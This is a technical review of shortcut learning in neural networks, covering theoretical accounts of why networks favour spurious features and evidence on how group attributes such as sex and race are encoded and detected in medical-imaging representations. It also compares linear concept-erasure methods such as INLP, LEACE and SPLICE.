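for any two examples $x$ and $x'$, where $P_\perp$ projects onto everything outside that subspace. In words, swapping the rest of the input for another example's barely changes the output. A second condition is that a separate model trained only on $P_\perp x$ is accurate, so the network is ignoring useful information. Morwani and colleagues proved that this happens when the features are independent given the label and a single threshold on one of them separates the classes with a large enough gap. An infinitely wide network with one hidden layer, if its training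 converges, then depends on that feature alone, no matter how many others could classify the data with a more complicated boundary. They also found low-dimensional dependence in networks trained on Waterbirds and on Imagenette, a small collection of photographs.

### A shortcut next to an XOR rule

These results do not show how the features compete during training. LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, track this competition from the first training step in an ordinary nonlinear network. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) is the standard training procedure, which repeatedly adjusts the weights to lower the loss on a small batch of examples.

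Each input is a list of $d$ numbers, each +1 or −1. The label is +1 if the first two numbers differ and −1 if they are the same, a rule known as exclusive or (XOR). The third number agrees with the label except in a fraction $\lambda$ of examples, called the minority. The remaining numbers are noise.

| $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Label $y=-x_1x_2$ | $x_3$ in the majority | $x_3$ in the minority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
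| +1 | −1 | +1 | +1 | −1 |
| −1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | −1 |
| +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | +1 |
| −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | +1 |

No weighted sum $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$ can predict this label better than chance. Reversing the signs of both inputs reverses the sign of the sum but doesn't change the label. For example, (+1, −1) and (−1, +1) have the same label but opposite sums, so the sum predicts one correctly and the other incorrectly. The same is true of (+1, +1) and (−1, −1), and all four combinations are equally common, so the accuracy is 50%. Adding a constant could get three of the four right, but the units in this network have no constants.

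A rule that uses only the third input is correct on every majority example and wrong on every minority example, so its overall accuracy is $1-\lambda$. The XOR rule is always correct, and four ReLU units can compute it, since $\frac12(|x_1-x_2| - |x_1+x_2|)$ equals the label in every row of the table.

The network has one hidden layer. Each hidden unit takes a weighted sum of the inputs, replaces it with zero if it is negative, and multiplies the result by an output weight $a$. All weights start small and random. Each batch contains only new examples, so the network cannot succeed by memorising.

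In Phase Ia, a very short opening phase, each unit's weight on $x_3$ takes the same sign as its output weight $a$. A unit with a positive $a$ raises the score. The loss therefore falls if the unit responds more strongly when $x_3$ is +1, because the label is then usually +1 too.

In Phase Ib, the weight on the shortcut feature $x_3$ grows exponentially. Each step increases it by roughly $\eta(|w_3| + \theta)$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\theta$ the size of the initial weights. The weights for the XOR rule can also grow in proportion to their size, but the term that starts their growth is smaller by a factor of about $\sqrt d$, because $x_3$ predicts the label by itself while $x_1$ is useful only in combination with $x_2$. A unit's weights move towards XOR only on inputs that bring its sum close enough to zero for $x_1$ and $x_2$ to determine whether it switches on, and such inputs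 are rare at first. By the end of this phase, the network's prediction matches $x_3$ on almost every input.

**Phase II: the core feature starves.** This phase takes up most of the training. The majority examples now have some positive margin $\gamma$ and the minority examples a margin of about $-\gamma$. In a simplified version with one unit, the examples push the network towards the XOR rule with a combined strength of

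$$\frac{1-\lambda}{1+e^{\gamma}} + \frac{\lambda}{1+e^{-\gamma}}$$

The first term comes from the majority and the second from the minority. They add up because XOR is right for both groups. At the start, $\gamma$ is 0 and the total is 0.5. The two groups push the shortcut's weight in opposite directions, so it stops growing when the terms are equal. The total is then $2\lambda(1-\lambda)$, which is 0.18 if a tenth of the examples are exceptions and 0.02 if a hundredth are. It is small because the network already classifies the majority confidently and the minority has few examples. In the full network, the large weight on $x_3$ also keeps $x_1$ and $x_2$ from determining whether a unit switches on, except in rare cases, which weakens the push towards XOR further.

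The theorem puts these phases together. It requires $\lambda$ to be much smaller than $1/\log d$, along with conditions on the learning rate, the number of units, the initial weights and the batch size. After about $\log(d)/\eta$ steps, or slightly fewer if the initial weights are larger, it guarantees with probability at least $1-d^{-C}$ that

$$\text{majority accuracy} \ge 1-d^{-C}, \qquad \text{minority accuracy} \le d^{-C}$$

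where $C$ is a large constant. Margalit Glasgow had proved in 2024 that the same kind of network learns XOR in about this many steps if there is no shortcut. Adding $x_3$ therefore leaves the network wrong on nearly all of the minority at a point when it would otherwise have learned the correct rule.

The condition on $\lambda$ seriously limits the theorem because it requires exceptions to become increasingly rare as the number of inputs grows, whereas on Waterbirds they are a fixed 5%. The theorem also covers only a set amount of training, so it does not rule out the network learning XOR later.

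Preliminary evidence suggests that the network learns the core feature if $\lambda$ stays constant. In simulations with 100 inputs and ten hidden units, the shortcut weights grew and then shrank when exceptions were common enough, and several units learned the XOR rule around step 500. Those units had little weight on $x_3$, but other units kept their weight on it, so the network learned the core feature without losing the shortcut. With enough exceptions, the network eventually classified both groups correctly.

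LaBonte and Muthukumar also derive a formula for when the core feature overtakes the shortcut in a single idealised unit. If the core weight is 0.01 when the shortcut stops growing, the formula gives about $13/\eta$ steps for $\lambda = 0.1$, $59/\eta$ for $\lambda = 0.01$ and $404/\eta$ for $\lambda = 0.001$. This suggests that longer training can help, but that far more steps are needed when exceptions are rare. A later section examines whether real networks learn core features well enough for a new last layer to use them.

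Low accuracy on minority examples becomes a fairness gap only if those examples are more common in one group of people. Bell and Sagun found that joint training widened the gaps between their balanced groups, and they blame simplicity bias for this too.

### The pull towards large margins

Simplicity may explain which feature a network learns first, but Puli, Zhang and colleagues argue in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (2023) that it does not explain why the network fails to switch to a better feature later. In their example, the core feature and the shortcut are equally simple in form. The core feature is the label itself. The shortcut agrees with the label in 90% of the training examples and is multiplied by 10, and the remaining inputs are noise. A linear classifier with 300 inputs, trained on 1,000 examples, classified all of them correctly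 but was less than 40% accurate on test data in which the shortcut usually disagreed with the label.

Puli and colleagues explain that if a straight boundary can separate the training data, standard training with the logarithmic loss moves towards the *max-margin* rule, the one with the smallest sum of squared weights that gives every training example a margin of at least 1. A weight of 1 on the core feature achieves this, with a sum of 1. For examples that follow the shortcut, a weight of only 0.1 on the shortcut gives the same margin, and its square is 0.01. The exceptions then have a margin of −1, but the classifier can memorise them through the noise inputs. With 10 exceptions and 1,000 noise inputs, this adds about 0.04 to the sum, or somewhat more after allowing for random variation. Using the shortcut and memorising the exceptions therefore gives a smaller sum than the correct rule,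 although it fails on most new exceptions. They proved that this can happen even when the model has fewer weights than training examples.

If every training example must have the *same* margin, and there are fewer inputs than examples, the only possible rule in this setting uses the core feature alone. Puli and colleagues therefore tested four losses that discourage large margins, including spectral decoupling. Worst-group accuracy rose from 72.8% with standard training to between 79.4% and 82.8% with these losses on CelebA, and from 70.8% to between 75.9% and 80.5% on Waterbirds.

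Spectral decoupling beat standard training on CelebA by 9 points here and by 43 in the original paper, although its own accuracy was similar in both (81.4% and 83.2%). Most of the difference comes from standard training, whose accuracy varied by more than 20 points depending on the learning rate and on weight decay, a penalty on large weights. Part of what looks like an unavoidable bias towards shortcuts can therefore come from the choice of settings. But choosing those settings required validation images with group labels. Without those labels, standard training reached 57.5% and spectral decoupling 70.3%.

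*Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (Lim, Kim and Moon, 2026) suggests that large margins are only part of the explanation. It studies linear networks using the neural tangent kernel (NTK), which describes how a training step on one example changes the output for another. The kernel splits what a very wide network learns into separate patterns, called eigenfunctions, and the network learns those with larger eigenvalues faster. Lim and colleagues modelled the data as clusters, most of which follow the shortcut. Patterns that match the larger clusters have larger eigenvalues, which explains why the network learns shortcuts early.

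These patterns also keep more influence after training. If the cluster centres are at right angles and at distance 1 from the origin, the weight of the pattern for cluster $k$ under squared-error loss has size

$$\frac{\pi_k}{s + \pi_k}$$

where $\pi_k$ is the cluster's share of the data and $s$ is the average variance within clusters. For $s = 0.25$, a cluster with 45% of the data gets a weight of 0.64 and one with 5% gets 0.17. If there were no variation within clusters, both weights would be 1.

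Spectral decoupling does not remove this imbalance. As its penalty grows, the decision boundary approaches the one produced by squared-error loss, which still favours the shortcut. This is compatible with the proof about equal margins, which assumes that the core feature equals the label exactly. When the core feature varies within each class, as it does in photographs, a linear rule generally cannot give every example the same margin.

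Lim and colleagues also measured availability in a pretrained ResNet-18 on Waterbirds and CelebA, by how closely a labelling of the images matched the kernel's leading patterns. Shortcut labels matched better than the true labels. But they found these shortcut labels by inspecting the network's test predictions, so the result partly reflects how they chose the labels.

### Regularisation and over-parameterisation

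Penalising large weights is a common way to prevent overfitting, but it can also increase reliance on a shortcut. Bombari and Mondelli (2025), in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, analysed ridge regression, which minimises squared error plus a penalty on the squared weights. In their setup, the label depends only on the core feature, and the shortcut is correlated with that feature. When there are more examples than input variables, the fitted model depends systematically on the shortcut with the penalty but not without it.

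A penalty on the weights favours features on a large scale, because they need only small weights to have a large effect. Suppose the label equals the core feature, which has a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.8 with the shortcut, and the penalty strength is 0.5. If the shortcut's standard deviation is also 1, a change of one standard deviation moves the prediction by 0.53 for the core feature and 0.25 for the shortcut. If the shortcut's standard deviation is 10, a change of one standard deviation in each feature moves the prediction by 0.42 for the core feature and 0.46 for the shortcut.

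In Bombari and Mondelli's full model, both features have many dimensions, and the shortcut is simple if most of its variance lies in a few directions. When they evened out the background's variance across directions in small photographs of boats and trucks, the model relied less on the background. They also proved that, given enough data, the penalty with the lowest error on data like the training set falls where reliance on the shortcut is positive and still rising with the penalty. A developer who tunes the penalty for ordinary test accuracy will therefore choose a model that uses the shortcut.

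A large model can rely on the shortcut even when the penalty is set to zero. Bombari and Mondelli studied *over-parameterised* networks, with a fixed random hidden layer and far more hidden units than examples. Without any explicit penalty, these networks' predictions match those of ridge regression with a positive penalty. The size of this implicit penalty depends on the type of unit. With a common nonlinear unit, it was about 0.05, and the model relied on the shortcut. With a nearly linear unit, it was about 0.005, and reliance almost disappeared.

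In all three accounts, linear models learn shortcuts, whereas Hermann and colleagues found linear networks relatively unbiased. The results differ because they rest on different assumptions. Hermann and colleagues' theorem assumes almost no variation within classes, and their experiments had 3,200 training examples for 100 inputs. The max-margin account requires enough noise inputs for the model to memorise the exceptions, the ridge regression account requires a penalty, and the kernel account requires variation within clusters. Training can therefore favour a shortcut for several independent reasons, and a remedy aimed at one may leave the others in place.

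### What "low-dimensional" refers to

Claims that shortcuts are "simple" or "low-dimensional" draw on all of this work, but the terms do not mean the same thing throughout.

| Work | What makes a feature simple or strong | Where dimension comes in |
|---|---|---|
| Shah and colleagues | Few straight pieces in the boundary | Every feature is one-dimensional, including the complex ones |
| Pezeshki and colleagues | Large strength in a linear approximation of the network | Each feature is one direction in that approximation |
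| Morwani and colleagues | A single threshold separates the classes | The output depends on a small subspace of the input, with one dimension in the theorem |
| Hermann and colleagues | Large amplification or easy extraction | Both features are single numbers |
| Puli and colleagues | Large scale | Both features are single inputs |
| LaBonte and Muthukumar | Predicts the label by itself | The shortcut is one input and the core feature combines two |
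| Bombari and Mondelli | Variance concentrated in a few directions | Both features have the same number of dimensions |
| Lim and colleagues | Large eigenvalue of the kernel | Each feature is one pattern of outputs |

Only Morwani and colleagues define simplicity bias by the number of dimensions a network uses, and they count dimensions of the input. Step 3 of the argument concerns the representation just before the last layer, where the network can use a different number of dimensions. In the XOR network, for example, the shortcut is a single input, but by the end of the first phase every hidden unit has a large weight on it, so deleting one unit would leave the shortcut in all the others.

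## Where a shortcut sits in a representation

One direction in a representation often carries much of the information about a group attribute such as sex, but finding that direction does not show that the classifier uses it. Detection tools also give conflicting results about which attributes a representation contains. The evidence therefore supports a weaker claim than step 3 of the argument, which says that a shortcut occupies a small part of the representation and that a probe or similar tool can find it.

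### Four senses of "geometry"

Papers that discuss the "geometry" of a representation can mean directions, dimension, spread or distance, and each has its own measure.

Researchers usually estimate an attribute's direction by subtracting one group's average representation from the other's, or by training a linear probe and taking its weights. The two results can differ, because a probe also takes into account how the coordinates vary together. The cosine measures how close a shortcut direction $u$ is to a task direction $v$:

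$$\frac{|u^\top v|}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

The cosine of the angle between two directions is 0 when they are at right angles and 1 when they coincide. But angles depend on the choice of coordinates. For example, the directions (1, 1) and (1, −1) are at right angles. If we triple the first coordinate of every representation and divide the matching weights in the last layer by three, the angle shrinks to 37 degrees without changing the network's predictions. Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025) show in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* that task and group directions can be at right angles in the raw representation but not after whitening, which rescales the data so that all directions have equal variance and no correlation. This matters because the standard method for erasing an attribute with the least distortion is guaranteed to preserve the task directions only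 if they are at right angles to the group directions after whitening.

The dimension of an attribute is the number of directions one has to remove from the representation before no linear classifier can predict the attribute better than chance. Holstege and colleagues use the known result that this happens exactly when the covariance between the representation and the attribute is zero. For an attribute with two values, that covariance is a single vector, parallel to the difference between the group averages. Removing one direction is therefore always enough on the data used to compute it, and an attribute with $k$ categories needs at most $k-1$. Finding that sex is "one-dimensional" in this sense reveals nothing about shortcuts, because the same holds for any two-valued attribute in any representation. Experiments are needed to determine what a nonlinear classifier can still find after the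 removal.

Spread describes how much the representations vary in each direction. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction with the most variance, then the one with the most remaining variance, and so on. These directions are called components, and a simple measure of effective rank is the number needed to account for 90% of the variance. Groups sometimes differ along the leading components. In *Risk of Bias in Chest Radiography Deep Learning Foundation Models* (2023), men and women differed visibly along all four leading components of a general-purpose X-ray network, but not along those of a network trained on CheXpert.

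The distance between group averages is meaningful only relative to the spread within groups. Dividing the distance by the within-group standard deviation gives Cohen's $d$. If two equally large groups follow bell curves with $d = 0.2$ on one coordinate, the best threshold identifies the group correctly 54% of the time. With 100 independent coordinates like this, the combined $d$ is 2 and the accuracy is 84%. An attribute can therefore lie along a single direction that involves every coordinate slightly, so no single coordinate reveals much. Neural collapse, covered in a later section, also concerns distances and spread, but for classes instead of groups.

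### The linear subspace hypothesis

The idea that a few directions capture a group attribute became popular through work on word embeddings, the lists of numbers that language software uses to represent words. In 2016, Bolukbasi and colleagues computed the differences between paired words such as "man" and "woman", and used PCA to find the main directions of difference. They then removed those directions by projection. In *Exploring the Linear Subspace Hypothesis in Gender Bias Mitigation*, Vargas and Cotterell (2020) stated the assumption behind this method, which is that a linear subspace can represent gender bias.

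Vargas and Cotterell tested whether a linear subspace captures gender bias in word embeddings. They built a nonlinear version of the linear bias-removal method with kernel PCA, which can also find curved structure. If gender had an important curved component, the nonlinear version should have removed more of it. They then trained a nonlinear classifier to tell male from female words. For one set of embeddings, its accuracy fell from 97.4% to 70.2% after the linear method and to 71.6% after a typical nonlinear one. For another set, it fell from 97.8% to 75.7% after the linear method and to 75.4% after the nonlinear one. They concluded that a linear subspace captures gender bias well.

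The large drop suggests that much of the gender information was linear, but guessing would give about 50%, so a good deal remained. The similar results of the two methods show only that these kernels did not remove the remaining information, and Vargas and Cotterell acknowledge that another nonlinear technique might do better. *Kernelized Concept Erasure* (2022) notes that other researchers had already questioned how effective the 2016 method on which the test was based is.

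Recent work mostly discusses a broader version, the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that networks represent concepts in general as directions. *Do vision models know that three is three?* (2026) distinguishes two claims this can involve, that a flat boundary separates the groups and that changing the attribute moves every example in the same direction. A successful probe shows only the first. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) concludes that the strongest version, in which all features are universal and cleanly separated directions, is "almost certainly false" for transformer language models, although directions approximate some features well. According to *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), such claims are well defined only for a particular model, a location inside it, a definition of the feature and a dataset.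 A sex direction found in one network on X-rays from Boston would therefore need retesting in another network or on X-rays from another hospital.

Tsoy (2025), in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, compared image networks trained on clean and skewed data, including Waterbirds and CelebA, and measured how much each layer contributed to the loss of accuracy. The contributions were spread throughout the network, with early layers mainly encoding the shortcut and later layers mainly losing core features. Location matters because editing the final representation cannot restore any part of a core feature that the later layers have lost.

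### Decodable, used and harmful

It takes separate evidence to show that a probe can predict race from a representation, that the classifier relies on race, and that this reliance harms Black patients. Researchers often infer each claim from the one before it.

*AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (Gichoya and colleagues, 2022) showed that networks can predict patients' race from chest X-rays with high accuracy. It also showed that race can be predicted from the representations of models trained to detect disease, and concluded that such models were at risk of using race in their decisions. *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* (Glocker, Jones and colleagues, 2023) examined that inference by freezing a disease detection network trained on CheXpert and training a new last layer to predict race. The AUC was between 0.78 and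 0.80 for white, Asian and Black patients. It was between 0.77 and 0.79 with a network trained only on ImageNet, a collection of everyday photographs, and between 0.67 and 0.75 even with a network with random weights.

The ImageNet network wasn't trained on X-rays, so it can't have learned to detect race in them. Its features are general enough for a new layer to combine them into a race classifier. The similar result for the disease network is therefore no evidence that training on disease taught it to detect race. *Generalisable deep learning method for mammographic density prediction across imaging techniques* similarly reports that, for mammograms, race was about equally predictable from models of breast density whether or not their training data included different racial groups.

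A new last layer could predict sex from the disease network with an AUC above 0.90, but there was no sign that the network used sex to predict disease. Men and women did not differ significantly along any of the four leading components, or in the network's scores for "No Finding" (p = 0.18) and pleural effusion (p = 0.24). This does not rule out a small effect, or effects that cancel out. Glocker and colleagues also trained a network to predict disease, sex and race together. Its leading component separated patients by sex and its second by disease. It detected disease about as accurately as the network trained only on disease, so even the largest direction in a representation may matter little for the task.

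Changing a representation directly is a stronger test of whether the network uses the information in it. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) tested image networks that count objects this way. In the final layer, a probe could read the count from the parts of the representation corresponding to the objects, but replacing those parts did not affect the answer. In the middle layers, replacing them did change the answer, although probes recovered little about the count there. Probe accuracy at a layer therefore may not show whether the network uses the information there.

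Showing that a model uses an attribute does not show that this use harms a group. With one threshold for everyone, a CheXpert model wrongly labelled 23% of Black patients who had some abnormality as "No Finding", compared with 20% of white patients. The gap disappeared when Glocker and colleagues balanced the test set for race, age and how common the condition was, so it probably came from the make-up of the test set. For pleural effusion, a gap remained after balancing. The model found 72% of cases in Black patients, 78% in white patients and 80% in Asian patients. They found no strong evidence that the model used race, though their statistical tests suggested some association between race and its scores. Both tasks shared one representation, so race was equally decodable in each, and decodability could not have predicted which gap would remain.

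### Thirteen detectors and random noise

Probes are one of many tools for finding shortcuts. *ShortKit-ML*, released in April 2026, combines more than 20 detection methods. Its developers tested 13 that use only the representations, labels and group attributes. They ran these methods on 2,000 CheXpert images processed by seven networks and about 1,500 MIMIC-CXR images processed by four. For every network, at least five of the 13 methods flagged sex, age and race.

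These counts overstate the evidence because three of the detectors flagged a shortcut every time the developers tested them on random numbers with no difference between groups. One looks for a bias direction with PCA, one searches for small sets of coordinates that are sufficient for a prediction, and one measures demographic parity. Of the other ten detectors, three to five flagged each attribute on CheXpert, and two or three did on MIMIC-CXR.

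A fourth detector, based on frequencies, also flagged noise every time at the largest size tested, 512 numbers per example. Many of the image networks produce longer representations than that. If we exclude this detector too, only a clustering detector still flags race and age in three of the four networks on MIMIC-CXR.

The detectors also gave conflicting results. The probe flagged sex in most networks but never race or age. The developers suggest that race is encoded in a weaker, more distributed or nonlinear way. Glocker and colleagues' results make nonlinearity an unlikely explanation, because a linear layer predicted race from their networks' representations with an AUC of almost 0.8. They trained that layer on 76,205 images, so the smaller samples and fixed detection thresholds in *ShortKit-ML* may explain the difference. Age and race triggered exactly the same detectors within each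 network, and the developers note that thresholds can hide differences.

A paper's conclusion can therefore depend on which detector it uses. Among the CheXpert patients labelled "No Finding", only the bias-direction detector, which flags everything, flagged sex. A study would have reported a shortcut if it had used that detector alone, but not if it had used only a probe. At a minimum, researchers should run their detector on random data with the same number of examples and dimensions, and treat a negative result from a small sample with caution.

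Requiring detectors to agree can prevent false alarms, but it can also hide real information. In tests on artificial data, requiring at least seven of 12 detectors to agree produced no false alarms. On the full MIMIC-CXR sample, no attribute triggered more than six detectors, so the rule would miss sex, even though a probe could predict it almost perfectly from one of the networks. Detectors also test only what the representation contains, and their developers say that detecting an attribute does not imply that the model relies on it or that it causes harm.

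### The angle between two probes

The angle between the shortcut and the task may be more informative than decodability alone. In *Measuring and Mitigating Shortcut Reliance in Language Models with Probe-Based Representation Entanglement*, a student workshop paper, Singh (2026) trained one probe for the task and another for the shortcut, then computed the cosine between their weights. Singh fine-tuned two one-billion-parameter language models, Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3, on data in which 99% of examples followed a shortcut. The shortcuts were capital letters in negative reviews, a prefix naming the speaker, and word overlap between the sentences in MultiNLI.

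Singh then added a penalty on the alignment between the two directions. On test data where the shortcut no longer helped, accuracy rose by 10 points in both models for capital letters (from 69.6% to 79.6% and from 61.2% to 71.2%) and for word overlap (from 80.2% to 90.2% and from 81.3% to 91.3%). For the speaker prefix, accuracy fell by 0.2 points in both models. Although probes could decode the prefix almost perfectly, Singh argues that the prefix did less damage because its direction was nearly at right angles to the task direction.

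This is an interesting idea, but the evidence is weak. All four gains are exactly ten points. With 2,000 test examples, each result should vary by about a point by chance, so four identical gains would be surprising even if the true effect were the same each time. The main experiments used a single random seed, and an appendix labels the variation between seeds "illustrative". The speaker prefix is also a poor example of a harmless shortcut. In Llama, it caused a 14-point gap between test data with and without the shortcut, almost the same as the 15 points for word overlap. Singh reports a final cosine of 0.007 for the prefix, but the plots of Llama's later layers during training show values of roughly 0.1 to 0.15 for both shortcuts.

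More generally, probe weights are an unreliable guide to what a model uses, because a feature can have a large weight in the probe but little effect on the model's output. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a probe for truthfulness in a nine-billion-parameter language model. They split the model's internal activity into thousands of features and ranked these in two ways: by alignment with the probe and by how strongly the model's true-or-false answer responded to them. The two top-100 lists shared only 12 features. Removing 16 features that ranked highly on both lists changed 13% of answers, compared with 6% for 16 features that only the probe weighted heavily and 1% for random ones. These results come from one model in one setting.

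### Cutting the tail of a fine-tuning update

Researchers can also look for the shortcut in the weights. Sun and Troitskii (2026), in *Shortcuts in the Tail*, start with a pretrained language model and fine-tune it on a task. They subtract the old weights from the new ones and split each matrix of changes into components using the singular value decomposition:

$$\Delta W = W_{\text{tuned}} - W_{\text{base}} = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^\top$$

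Each component responds to one input direction $v_i$ and writes to one output direction $u_i$, with strength $\sigma_i$. Sun and Troitskii keep only the strongest components and add these back to the original weights, without further training. They measure the gap in accuracy between examples that follow the shortcut and those that do not. The table gives the largest percentage reduction in this gap that they found with a loss of less than two points of accuracy. The task in FEVER is to check claims against evidence, and the task in QQP is to recognise questions that mean the same thing.

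| Model (parameters) | CivilComments | MultiNLI | FEVER | QQP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 (0.5 billion) | 68 | 41 | 42 | 45 |
| Gemma 3 (1 billion) | 42 | 23 | 34 | 45 |
| Qwen2.5 (7 billion) | 60 | 45 | 44 | 38 |

The gap shrank in all 12 cases. The abstract reports reductions of up to fivefold, but the largest of these 12 is 68%, or about threefold. On CivilComments, keeping the weakest components instead made accuracy collapse faster than the gap shrank, and keeping random ones gave results in between, so the order of the components matters. Components can be deleted without group labels, but choosing the number that reduces the gap most requires them.

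Sun and Troitskii suggest that the task mostly uses the strong components, while the shortcut mostly uses the weak ones. This seems to conflict with the idea that shortcuts are the dominant directions. For example, LaBonte and Muthukumar proved that the shortcut comes to dominate in the XOR network from the previous section.

The two results concern different things, which explains part of the conflict. Singular values of an update measure how much fine-tuning changed the weights, not how much the representation varies. A pretrained model may already represent a shortcut strongly, so that a small change is enough to make the classifier use it. The "tail" is also large. The best results came from keeping only 5% to 20% of the components, and about three quarters of the components are needed to reach 90% of the update's total squared strength, so the update has no clear low-rank structure.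 Deleting most of the components also moves the model back towards its original weights, and the original model may have had a smaller gap. Sun and Troitskii acknowledge that they cannot tell how much of the improvement comes from this.

A control experiment by Sun and Troitskii suggests that the strength of the shortcut matters. They added a marker to every negative film review in the training data and to none of the positive ones. The fine-tuned model followed the marker and was only 51% accurate on test reviews where the marker was uninformative. Truncation raised accuracy to 87%, but only by returning the model almost to its original state, which was 88% accurate. The reviews still expressed positive or negative opinions, so the model could have learned from more than the marker, contrary to what Sun and Troitskii say. A better description is that the perfect shortcut displaced the core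 feature, as in the XOR network, and left nothing useful in the strong components. Deleting the weakest components would then fail for the strongest shortcuts, while deleting the strongest components could remove the core feature when the shortcut is weak.

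## Erasing a group direction from a trained representation

Step 4 of the argument is that a network can lose a shortcut or group direction without losing information about the task. Linear erasure tests this most directly because it applies a formula to a finished representation and leaves the encoder unchanged. Adversarial methods, covered in the next section, remove the attribute while the encoder is still training. Linear erasure reliably prevents newly trained linear classifiers from recovering the attribute. How much it harms task performance depends largely on how strongly the group and the label are correlated in the data.

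### Why zero covariance is enough

Let $z'$ be the representation after erasure and $A$ an attribute with the values 0 and 1, such as sex. Linear erasure requires $\mathrm{Cov}(z', A) = 0$, as described in the previous section, which means that the two groups have the same average representation.

Any linear score then has the same average in both groups. The usual losses are convex, so replacing every score in a group with the group's mean score never increases the average loss. Since both groups have the same mean score, a constant prediction does at least as well as any linear classifier. Conversely, if the groups' average representations differ, adding a small linear term in the direction of the difference to the best constant score gives a lower loss than any constant.

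"No better than chance" refers to the loss here, and a hand-set threshold can still predict the group more accurately than chance. Suppose everyone in one group has the value 0 on some coordinate, while 90% of the other group have −1 and 10% have 9. Both groups average 0, so training a linear classifier on this coordinate yields a constant. But if the groups are equally large, a threshold at −0.5 classifies 95% of people correctly.

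The guarantee also covers only the data used to compute the erasure. In *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) erased attributes from CelebA representations and trained new linear classifiers to predict the erased attributes. On new faces, the classifiers reached an average AUC of 0.54 to 0.55, slightly above chance.

### From repeated probes to a single formula

In 2020, Shauli Ravfogel and colleagues proposed iterative nullspace projection (INLP). The method trains a linear classifier to predict the attribute from the representation, then projects out the direction of the classifier's weights. It repeats these steps on the projected representation until a new linear classifier can no longer predict the attribute.

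The repetition is necessary because a classifier's weights may not point along the difference between the group averages. For example, a representation might have two coordinates, each with variance 1 and a correlation of 0.8 between them, where the group averages differ only in the first. A least-squares probe gives the coordinates weights in the ratio 1 to −0.8, because the second coordinate helps cancel variation in the first that is unrelated to group. Projecting away this direction leaves 62% of the length of the difference between the averages. A second round removes the rest, but it also removes the only remaining dimension.

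A related problem is that INLP introduces random modifications into the representation, as Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) point out in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*. If performance then drops, it is hard to know whether removing the attribute or these other changes caused the drop.

Spectral removal computes the covariance between the representation and the attribute, then projects out the directions in which this covariance is largest. This avoids the loop. A two-valued attribute has only one such direction, so one step is enough. In the example, spectral removal sets the first coordinate to zero and keeps the second.

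LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, reaches zero covariance with the smallest possible average squared change to the representation. Let $\mu$ be the average representation, $\Sigma$ the covariance matrix of its coordinates, and $c_A = \mathrm{Cov}(z, A)$ the vector of covariances between each coordinate and the attribute. For a two-valued attribute and an invertible $\Sigma$, the formula is

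$$z' = z - \frac{h^\top (z-\mu)}{h^\top c_A}\, c_A, \qquad h = \Sigma^{-1} c_A$$

Up to scale, the vector $h$ contains the weights of the best linear prediction of the attribute. LEACE predicts each person's group from the representation and subtracts a matching amount of the group difference $c_A$. This doesn't require the person's actual group. Spectral removal fits the same formula with $h = c_A$.

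In the two-coordinate example, LEACE replaces the first coordinate with 0.8 times the second, which is the part of the first that the second can predict. The average squared change is 0.36, compared with 1 for spectral removal.

### SPLICE and the task covariance

LEACE doesn't use the task label, so it can weaken the link between the representation and the label. Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters designed SPLICE (renamed SPLINCE in the published version) to prevent this. SPLICE removes the representation's covariance with the attribute and leaves its covariance with the label unchanged. Among projections that do both, it changes the representation least.

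Write $c_Y = \mathrm{Cov}(z, Y)$ for the covariance with the label. With one two-valued attribute and one two-valued label, SPLICE uses the formula above with a different $h$:

$$h = \Sigma^{-1}(c_A - \lambda c_Y), \qquad \lambda = \frac{c_Y^\top \Sigma^{-1} c_A}{c_Y^\top \Sigma^{-1} c_Y}$$

The number $\lambda$ measures how much the attribute and the task overlap. Subtracting $\lambda c_Y$ makes $h^\top c_Y = 0$, so the correction has no covariance with the label. This is impossible if $c_A$ and $c_Y$ are parallel, because erasing one then erases the other.

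For example, let $\Sigma$ be the identity matrix, $\mu = 0$, $c_A = (1, 0)$ and $c_Y = (0.6, 0.8)$. The first coordinate carries the attribute and part of the task, and the second only the task. For LEACE, $h = (1, 0)$. For SPLICE, $\lambda = 0.6$ and $h = (0.64, -0.48)$. The resulting projections are

$$P_{\text{LEACE}} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad P_{\text{SPLICE}} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0.75 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

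LEACE and SPLICE both reduce the covariance with the attribute to zero. LEACE changes the covariance with the task to (0, 0.8), while SPLICE keeps it at (0.6, 0.8), so SPLICE seems to have preserved the part of the task signal in the first coordinate.

In this example, SPLICE preserves no more information about the task than LEACE does. LEACE turns the representation $(z_1, z_2)$ into $(0, z_2)$, and SPLICE turns it into $(0.75z_2, z_2)$. Both remove whatever $z_1$ alone contained about the task, because the first coordinate after SPLICE is only a scaled copy of the second. A linear classifier with weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ on the SPLICE version gives the score $(0.75w_1 + w_2)z_2$, and a classifier on the LEACE version can produce the same score by giving $z_2$ the weight $0.75w_1 + w_2$.

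Theorem 2 in the SPLICE paper shows that if two projections remove the same directions, an unregularised linear classifier fitted afterwards makes the same predictions with either. LEACE, SPLICE and spectral removal all subtract a multiple of $c_A$ and differ only in the size of that multiple. Applying SPLICE to the output of LEACE gives the same result as applying it to the original representation, so the LEACE output contains everything a linear classifier could get from the SPLICE output. The reverse also holds. On chest X-rays, He and colleagues found that the AUC of refitted linear classifiers differed by at most 0.009 between LEACE and SPLICE.

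The choice between SPLICE and LEACE does matter if the new classifier has a penalty on large weights. In the example, the sum of squared weights needed to produce a given score is 64% as large with SPLICE as with LEACE, so the penalty suppresses the task signal less with SPLICE.

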